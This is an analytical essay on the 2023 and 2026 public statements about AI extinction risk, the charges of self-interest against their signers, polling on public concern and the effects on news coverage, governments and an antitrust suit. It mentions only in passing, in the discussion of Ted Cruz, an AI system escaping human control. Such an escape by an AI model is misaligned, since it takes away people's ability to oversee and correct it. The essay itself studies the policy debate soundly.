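The available evidence doesn't suggest that extinction risk has drawn much of researchers' attention away from AI's present harms. In the London survey of summer 2024, after more than a year of public talk about extinction, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. Conferences also published about as many papers on ethics as on safety. The effect on funding is harder to judge. Much of the money for dedicated safety organisations came from effective altruists who might otherwise have funded malaria nets, so it probably would not have gone to research on biased algorithms. If the two subjects compete for anything, it is most likely officials' attention, but no experiment has measured this.

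### The charge of self-interest

Yann LeCun made the best-known accusation against the company heads who signed the extinction statement. In late 2023, according to Futurism, he wrote that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. If a government required an expensive licence for every powerful model, OpenAI could afford one and a start-up might not. Other critics thought the warnings were advertising, because saying that a product could end the world makes it sound very powerful.

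*Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024), by a journalist who writes about the industry, answers both charges. It argues that if fear of extinction were good for business, the heads of the largest technology companies would have encouraged it, but nearly all of them did the opposite. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the danger overhyped, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used for AI, said that AI was no different from a microwave oven. In 2014, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings.

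This argument is stronger against the claim that the whole industry conspired than against the suspicion that a few companies gained. Amazon sells many things, whereas OpenAI in 2023 needed investors and recruits who believed it was close to a huge advance. Better evidence is that Altman wrote his warning about superhuman machines, which Senator Blumenthal later quoted, in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI and before he had any AI model to advertise.

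The companies' later actions fit badly with a plan to capture the regulators. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which the journalist describes as the first real attempt to impose binding safety rules in the United States, and the governor vetoed it. The companies might have opposed this bill because they hoped for a more convenient one. But Altman also gave up the measure that would have burdened small rivals most, a federal agency to license and audit AI models, which he had asked the US Senate for in 2023. When he returned in May 2025, he argued that regulation must not slow American companies down (Fortune, 2025) and said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" (Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*).

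A reader who commented on the journalist's article had a simpler explanation. OpenAI began as a safety organisation, the reader said, and Altman talked about extinction while that attracted money and support, then played it down when safety started to get in the way of profit. The journalist replied that Altman probably believed what he said in 2015, but agreed that he had since dropped the subject when it suited him. By September 2026 Altman was again supporting a slower pace. His emphasis has changed so often that his statements are weak evidence for either side of the argument.

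Musk signed the pause letter while he was starting a competitor, xAI. He registered the company in Nevada on 9 March 2023, nearly two weeks before the date on the letter (eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*), though many accounts put its founding after the letter because he announced it in July. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not disclosed the new company. Musk answered that the letter was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, as *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reported.

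Musk certainly stood to gain from a pause. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis pointed out that a limit set at GPT-4 would have stopped mainly OpenAI and given everyone else time to catch up, and that many signatories had links to companies that would benefit. But the same limit would have stopped xAI once it caught up, if the pause had lasted that long, and Musk had been giving the same warning about AI since 2014.

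Musk may also have believed that the technology was dangerous and that he was the right person to build it. In 2017 OpenAI's founders considered giving him a majority stake in a planned for-profit subsidiary and almost complete control of it, though he told the jury that his share was meant to shrink quickly (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). The trial could not settle whether his fears were sincere, because the judge told both sides not to argue about AI's danger to humanity. She remarked, however, that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands" (Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026)).

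Company heads' self-interest is a reason to give little weight to what they say about AI, whether alarming or reassuring. That reason does not apply to most of the AI professors who signed the statement on extinction, and a signer's self-interest does not affect whether the statement is true.

### Objections to the pause itself

Some people, including Geoffrey Hinton, declined to sign the pause letter because they thought a pause was unworkable. Hinton told the American broadcaster NPR that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", Mollman reported. Pichai called a pause a collective action problem, meaning that each company would be worse off if it stopped alone, even if all would be better off stopping together. Bill Gates and the US senator Mike Rounds also criticised the idea. BCS, the British professional body for information technology, argued that some countries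 and organisations would ignore a pause and that bad actors would gain an advantage.

The organisers had anticipated Hinton's objection by asking for a verifiable pause that covered every important developer. His objection is therefore strong against a pause by American companies alone but weaker against the one in the letter. The proposal's weak point was that no government had power over both American and Chinese laboratories. Still, the only way to find out whether rivals would cooperate is to ask them, and a year later some leading Chinese computer scientists endorsed limits on AI at the meeting in Beijing.

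Others objected to the wording. Mitchell thought it unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" covered, and she disliked how many questionable ideas the organisers took for granted. Organisers can easily test this kind of objection by changing the text and asking again. The Center for AI Safety's statement in May left out both the pause and the disputed wording, and Hinton and Gates signed it.

Andrew Ng did not sign, although he wrote about a week later, in a newsletter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, that he really respected some of the scientists who had. His reason, like LeCun's, was disagreement about the danger itself. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objected to both the March letter's proposal and its concern about superintelligence. He told the Financial Times that a pause was "not plausibly implementable" and that debating a takeover by a superintelligence was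 an absurd use of everyone's time.

### The opposing statements of 2023

BCS published its own three-sentence open letter on 18 July 2023. The signatories wrote that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". AI will be a "transformative force for good", they said, "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". They asked for professional standards, a code of conduct, international collaboration and properly funded regulation, with Britain in the lead. More than 1,370 people had signed by the day of publication, six weeks after BCS began collecting names. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, then at Oxford, and Austin Tate, an emeritus professor of AI at Edinburgh (BCS's *Open letter calls for AI to be recognised as force for good*). Most signatories were based in Britain, according to *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*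 (Taylor, 2023).

The BCS letter is the only well-known one that flatly denies the risk, but it gives no argument for the denial. The denial also fits poorly with the condition that follows it, since people could get the critical decisions wrong. The head of BCS said that AI would not "grow up like The Terminator", which few of the scientists worried about extinction had suggested. According to the sign-up page, people who added their names agreed that Britain could help lead on international standards (BCS's *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*). An engineer could easily have signed because of the standards and hardly thought about extinction. BCS also had an interest, because a professional body gains if the people who build AI need professional licences.

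The BCS letter had almost four times as many names as the extinction statement had on its first day. The Center for AI Safety collected the names of AI scientists and other notable people and checked each one, whereas BCS invited anyone who wanted to show support to sign. The difference in numbers therefore does not show that more experts disagreed with the statement than agreed with it.

In late October 2023 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised a different kind of opposition with its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) called that week an important moment in the debate, with President Biden issuing an executive order on AI and Britain holding its AI Safety Summit. The statement's 1,821 signatories defended open models, which anyone can download, study and change. They accepted that criminals could abuse such models, but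 said the same was true of secret ones, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight private control could protect people from society-wide harm. They also feared that hasty regulation would concentrate power in a few companies.

None of this contradicts the extinction statement. Mozilla's signatories borrowed its language, calling for openness to be a "global priority". They disagreed with restricting who may have the most powerful models, a policy some people had proposed in response to extreme risks. Their argument about scrutiny is strong for ordinary software, where outsiders find a fault and the owner repairs it. It is weaker for a dangerous AI model, because a company can correct or withdraw a model it runs on its own computers but cannot take back one that thousands of people have downloaded.

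The people who alleged self-interest could have done so here too. LeCun signed, and his employer, Meta, gave its models away. Seven of the first 82 signatories were from Meta, Hugging Face or the French company Mistral, which all depended on open models to some degree. Others had no such reason to sign, including Joy Buolamwini, who campaigns against bias in AI, and Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*.

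### Signatures and estimates of the risk

The same signature can come from people with opposite beliefs, and so can the same refusal.

| Person | Action | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| James Koppel, software researcher | Signed the pause letter | AI stronger than GPT-4 is not worth building if it has even a 1% chance of killing everyone |
| Moshe Vardi | Signed the pause letter | Present dangers come first, whether or not doomsday is coming |
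| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Refused to sign the pause letter | Extinction is very likely, and six months was far too short |
| Yann LeCun | Did not sign the pause letter | Fears of extinction are unfounded |

Signatures did not reliably show who believed in extinction risk. Judged by them, Koppel and Vardi would count as believers and Yudkowsky and Hinton as sceptics, which is wrong about Vardi and badly wrong about Yudkowsky. Hinton would count as a sceptic in March 2023 and a believer in May. His estimate of the risk did change that spring, but his objection to the pause was about China and would have applied however dangerous he thought AI was.

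Signing the extinction statement is better evidence of concern, because the statement has only one subject, but optimists signed it too. Altman signed in May 2023 and said in an interview that November, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." The two positions are consistent, since a person can want to reduce a risk they expect to avoid.

Some people signed statements that appear to oppose each other. According to a comment on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post from the time, Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, supported the extinction statement. Tang later supported Mozilla's statement on openness. The security expert Bruce Schneier also supported both statements. Within days of signing the extinction statement, he wrote on his blog that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI was a danger comparable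 to pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but no cause for panic, and the headlines surprised him.

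## Effects on news coverage, public opinion and government

The effects of the 2023 statements are hard to separate from those of other AI news at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The pause letter became public two weeks after GPT-4, Geoffrey Hinton announced in early May that he was leaving Google, and the Statement on AI Risk followed on 30 May. Journalists, voters and ministers would have paid more attention to AI that spring even if nobody had signed anything. The pause letter was itself partly a response to GPT-4.

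Simply comparing attitudes before and after a statement proves little about its effect. Better evidence includes an official citing the statement as a reason for acting, a poll asking an identical question before and after it, or an experiment in which only some people are shown it.

The table rates the effects people have claimed. "Documented" means someone involved said the effect occurred, or the record makes other explanations unlikely. "Plausible" means the timing fits, but other causes could explain the change equally well. "Unsupported" means the available evidence shows no such effect.

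| Claimed effect | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Statement on AI Risk gave politicians a warning to quote | Documented | Rishi Sunak quoted it |
| The 2023 statements caused a lasting rise in coverage of extinction | Plausible | AI coverage was already rising |
| The Statement on AI Risk made Americans more worried about extinction | Unsupported | Concern was slightly lower six months later |
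| The 2023 statements led to the Bletchley summit | Plausible | Sunak had other reasons to hold it |
| The 2023 statements led to President Biden's executive order | Plausible | The timing fits, but so does the release of ChatGPT |
| The pause letter slowed AI development | Unsupported | Companies did not pause |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation made extinction a mainstream news story | Documented | Broadcasters and politicians responded to him directly |
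| The warnings of September 2026 made Americans more negative about AI | Plausible | One poll moved by three points |
| The warnings of September 2026 produced a federal law | Unsupported | The main bill came first and has not passed |
| The calls for a slowdown led to an antitrust suit | Documented | The suit is about those calls |

### News coverage in 2023

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that the number of Swedish articles about AI jumped from January 2023, well before the pause letter. It sorted the articles by whether their main argument concerned a long-term risk, a short-term risk or no risk. Most made no argument about risk. Articles about short-term risks, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, increased the most. Those about long-term risks, including one that accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, increased only modestly.

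*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) concluded that coverage grew so much after November 2022 that almost any AI-related topic would have received more space. The number of stories about extinction would therefore have risen in 2023 even if the letters had no effect. A convincing test would compare the share of AI articles that mention extinction in the weeks just before and after each statement.

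*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a critical account of the coverage, also dates the change in tone to a company's release of another AI system after ChatGPT. It describes early articles, before that release, about copyright and students cheating with ChatGPT.

The statements certainly caused some coverage, since journalists reported on the list of 350 signatories itself. It is less clear whether they had a lasting effect. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found that, after ChatGPT's release, a larger share of the mentions of AI came in quotations and comments. Open letters supply such material, so they may have influenced which people journalists called in the months that followed, but the study does not test this.

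In a June 2023 article that The Living Library reposted, a journalist wrote that the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming absurd, had shifted. In the same article, Dan Hendrycks explained that the Center for AI Safety chose the word "extinction" for its statement because "existential risk" can mean different things to different people. The Center wanted to make the subject easier to talk about, and the article suggests it succeeded, but this was one journalist's impression two weeks after the statement.

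### One resignation compared with 1,300 signatures

Nobody seems to have published comparable article counts for October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released its superintelligence statement, or for September 2026, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But his resignation reached people the letters had not. His post had more than 170 million views about a week later, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him, the singer Sheryl Crow mentioned him on Instagram, and the celebrity news site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction.

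*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, came out less than two months before Coxon's warning and, like it, followed the attack on Hugging Face. The letter eventually had more than 1,300 names, including several chief scientists, whereas Coxon was a 27-year-old whom hardly anyone had heard of. His warning still spread further, possibly because a person who gives up a job makes a better story than a list of names. Another possible reason is that the employees wrote cautiously about losing the ability to understand or control AI, while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

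Before Coxon, resigning with a frightening message had not been enough to reach nearly as many people. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its decisions. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, writing that "the world is in peril".

*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) attributes the spread of the resignation story to changed circumstances. People had been raising the alarm for years with little effect, but in Lambert's account the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem then persuaded people outside the industry that AI might matter to them. This fits the failure of the earlier resignations. However, such explanations are easy to give afterwards, and Lambert himself thought that even seasoned commentators would not have predicted how far the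 story spread.

Coxon also had help. Mint's *The anonymous math geek who quit Anthropic* reports that he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and that researchers at non-profits quickly spread his statements. Some of those non-profits have funders connected to effective altruism. Critics saw a coordinated plot to secure rules that favour the biggest companies. Organised support probably helped the post spread, but many of the same people had been warning of catastrophe for years with much less success.

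Coxon's effect cannot be separated from everyone else's after the first day or two. Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague, publicly agreed with him, and four days after the resignation Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, which rival company heads endorsed. *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026) called this a series of "cascading events". Coxon started the cascade but did not necessarily cause all of it, since both of Amodei's stated reasons for slowing down predated the resignation.

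### The same poll question since 2023

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". The table gives the share who said they were very or somewhat concerned.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 36% |
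| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

YouGov (2023) first asked the question six days after the pause letter became public, so its polls cannot show how the letter affected concern. They are more informative about the Statement on AI Risk. When YouGov asked again that November, almost six months after the statement, 43% were concerned. Concern might have fallen further without the statement, but there is no sign that it rose.

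MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* put the figure at 36% by the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) reported a rise from 37% to 43% in the spring of 2025. Part of that rise may be chance, since the June sample had about 1,100 people and a margin of error of four points. Still, concern apparently fell in the year and a half after the most famous expert warning and rose in a spring without a comparable one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that statements drive public opinion.

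Concern that AI could end humanity now divides Americans more by politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. If Americans had simply been deferring to scientists, conservatives should have become more worried too. President Trump's rejection of the fears may have influenced his supporters, or liberals may have come to distrust AI companies for other reasons. The comparison covers three years, so it doesn't show how much of the change happened in September.

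Reuters and the polling company Ipsos came closer to testing the effect of that month's warnings. They had been asking about AI's impact on society since March 2026. In a poll that ended on 20 September, 39% said the impact was negative, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The poll had 1,277 respondents, so the three-point rise could be chance. It is also small given that 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. But the question was about AI's impact on society in general, so worry about extinction could have risen more.

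Americans had been turning against AI for at least a year by then. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. In *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, Birnbaum (2026) adds that 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points, and that 65% opposed building an AI data centre in their community. Many who supported a slowdown that September were probably thinking of their electricity bills or their jobs.

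### Why polls on extinction range from 27% to 63%

Estimates of how many Americans expect an AI catastrophe depend on the question asked. The most quoted figure comes from a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 adults. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of them thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

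The Yahoo/YouGov interviews began on 23 October 2025, the day after the Future of Life Institute released its superintelligence statement. There is no earlier figure to compare with the 53%, so the poll can't show whether the statement changed public opinion. Before reaching the question, people had also answered at least ten others about AI, including whether it had ever fooled them and whether they could have a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Those earlier questions may have affected their answers.

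In September 2026, the research company Public First asked 2,064 American adults for Politico about the risk of AI destroying humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought this almost certain to happen, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% in many headlines. SmarterArticles compared this with the 53% from the year before and concluded that belief had risen "on cue" after Coxon's warning. The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the two polls offered different answer options, and somebody who sees a moderate risk of a disaster may still think it unlikely. The different options could account for the entire increase.

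The Blaze also wrote that left and right had the same fear. On each side, 17% chose "almost certainly", but the three answers combined came to 72% on the left and 61% on the right. The two sides differed slightly more on a pause, which 58% of the left and 44% of the right supported.

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Irtafax, a Ukrainian-language news site, reports that 45% to 51% of respondents in each of the six countries wanted a pause in developing more powerful AI, and 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk. Similar answers in countries with different politics suggest that the American result is not merely a reaction to Trump.

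Few people treat the danger as urgent. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly. The largest protest about AI safety by February 2026 drew about 300 people to King's Cross in London, according to SmarterArticles. One explanation is that people give pollsters opinions they hardly hold. When YouGov asked in April 2023 about the end of the human race from any cause, 43% were concerned, fewer than the 46% who were concerned about AI and the 66% who were concerned about nuclear weapons. Concern about all causes together should be at least as high as concern about any one of them, so naming a danger must itself have made people worry about it.

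### Experiments on changing people's minds

The second YouGov poll of April 2023 included a small experiment on the pause letter. YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about a six-month pause. One was a plain question, one first mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and one mentioned both that call and the critics' view.

| Version of the question | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
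|---|---|---|
| No mention of the letter | 57% | 22% |
| Mentions the letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| Mentions the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |

Each version went to roughly 330 people, so a four-point difference could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, most supporters did not need to hear about any leaders. Some respondents already knew about the letter, which would weaken the effect of mentioning it. The question also called the signatories "technology leaders", so the result does not show how people would react to a statement by independent scientists. In the University of Zurich experiments, news headlines did have a small effect on readers' views of AI's dangers.

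An hour of argument may change people's opinions more than a headline does. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then from the audience. Kestin objected, for example, that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to understand human values. Attendees answered the same questions before and after the event.

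In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 attendees, who completed surveys both before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

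Newcomers changed the most.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The "20%" of experts who lowered their estimates were two people, so their row shows little except that the experts were hard to persuade. The pattern in the other rows is more convincing, and it fits the idea that many people have no settled view until somebody explains the argument to them.

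The study has no comparison group, and people answered immediately after an hour with a persuasive speaker, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and that some people may have felt pressure to give higher numbers, although the surveys were anonymous. Soares also had a book to promote. Respondents were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which could have raised the estimates both times.

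Agreement with the Statement on AI Risk rose from 93% to 96% in this audience. In July 2023, two months after the statement's release, 70% of American voters agreed with it, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Most voters evidently accepted the statement readily once they read it, but that does not show that it changed their minds.

### Governments in 2023

The statements' clearest effect on government was on what politicians said. Sunak quoted the Statement on AI Risk in October 2023 and cited the scientists' warning again at the AI Safety Summit, which he hosted at Bletchley Park that November. It is harder to show that the statements caused the summit, because his government announced it in early June, about a week after the statement, which is too little time to plan a meeting of world leaders from scratch. The statement may have helped him justify a plan he already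 had, or pushed the agenda towards extreme risks.

One lasting result of the summit was the AI Safety Institute, which Britain set up and has since renamed the AI Security Institute. Andy Burnham relied on a letter from the institute when he gave his own warning three years after the summit. If the 2023 statements influenced the summit at all, they probably had their greatest effect through the institute.

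Sam Altman testified at a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The statement covered in that article was published two weeks later, so it cannot have caused the hearing. The pause letter might have contributed, but senators had an obvious reason to question the head of OpenAI six months after the company released ChatGPT.

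President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. It set new standards for safety and security and included protections for citizens and workers, so it addressed many different concerns. The timing makes it plausible that the statements had some influence, but there is no direct evidence that Biden would have acted differently without them. Any influence they had on the order ended when Trump revoked it in January 2025.

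*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected officials in spring 2022 and a similar number in May and June 2023. The share who said government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT and the pause letter both came out between the two surveys. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts credit ChatGPT for the change, but say they cannot rule out other influences.

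The officials' expectations also suggest that the statements had little influence on them. Large majorities expected more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), which were not the dangers the Center for AI Safety had in mind. State legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and passed 14. Many dealt with issues such as police use of AI, privacy and faked political advertisements. This is some evidence against the fear that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from present harms, at least in the states.

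The pause letter's main request failed. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded in 2025 that the letter had made headlines but had not affected the industry's pace. No company has said that it held back a model because of the letter, though development would arguably have been even faster without it. Even one of the letter's organisers thought the companies had sped up.

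### Politicians after the warnings of September 2026

The most ambitious American proposal, a bill to ban superintelligence, came before Coxon's resignation. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of AI companies in August 2026 to ask for a pause, according to the Los Angeles Times. He and Congressman Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, according to SmarterArticles. It would forbid the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator had set safety rules, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. They formally introduced it to the public on 23 September, when it could attract far more attention.

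California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI bills in the week of the resignation. One creates a framework for independent organisations that check whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. The legislature could not have written and passed both bills in a few days, so the warnings did not produce these laws either. At most, they made it harder for Newsom to veto them.

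Trump dismissed the warnings. Asked on 11 September whether he was concerned about extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any", and said he worried about losing the AI race. SmarterArticles reports that he later called the fears a hoax. On 19 September he announced plans for an AI force. His voters were less dismissive, with 44% wanting a pause and 40% not wanting one. But almost half also thought the United States must stay ahead even if that meant taking risks.

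In Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, Senator Ted Cruz calls Coxon's words "scary as hell" but opposes a pause as "an impossible endeavor", because China would not stop. He said that if there had to be killer robots, he would prefer American ones. This is a cruder form of Hinton's objection to the 2023 pause, but a machine that escaped human control would not serve any country's interests. Cruz's reply shows that a warning can alarm a politician without changing his policy.

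China called the American executives' concerns "fearmongering", Mint reported. But the Chinese and American governments already had AI safety on the agenda for a meeting later in September, so the warnings did not put it there. Axios reported that the United States then announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The warnings may have made these easier to agree on. In Europe, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised talks with the leading laboratories and international cooperation on testing models and giving early warning of danger.

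None of this forced any company to slow down. Understanding AI noted that the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess and that no AI law was likely to pass before the new year. Any slowdown in the autumn would therefore have to be voluntary, and some company leaders seemed willing to slow down mainly if their rivals did too.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers accused the companies of an illegal agreement and cited the companies' leaders' public support for slower development as part of their evidence.

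American competition law forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, because customers then get less or pay more, but it allows them to reach the same decision separately. The subscribers can point out that competing executives backed the same plan within hours. The companies can reply that each spoke publicly and for itself, and that supporting an idea doesn't mean agreeing to carry it out. Anthropic's promise to admit independent evaluators whatever its rivals did, for example, looks easier to defend than a shared limit on how fast models may improve.

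Kommersant's *Politico*, a report on the Public First poll, noted that a joint decision by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to slow down could look like collusion. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but said that guidance from regulators would help.

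Even if the subscribers lose their case, it could affect what companies do. A company's lawyers may now advise its executives not to discuss the speed of development with competitors, even when the executives believe that moving fast is dangerous. A law requiring companies to slow down would avoid much of this problem, because companies obeying the same law are not conspiring. Amodei asked for such a law in November, but only Congress can pass it.
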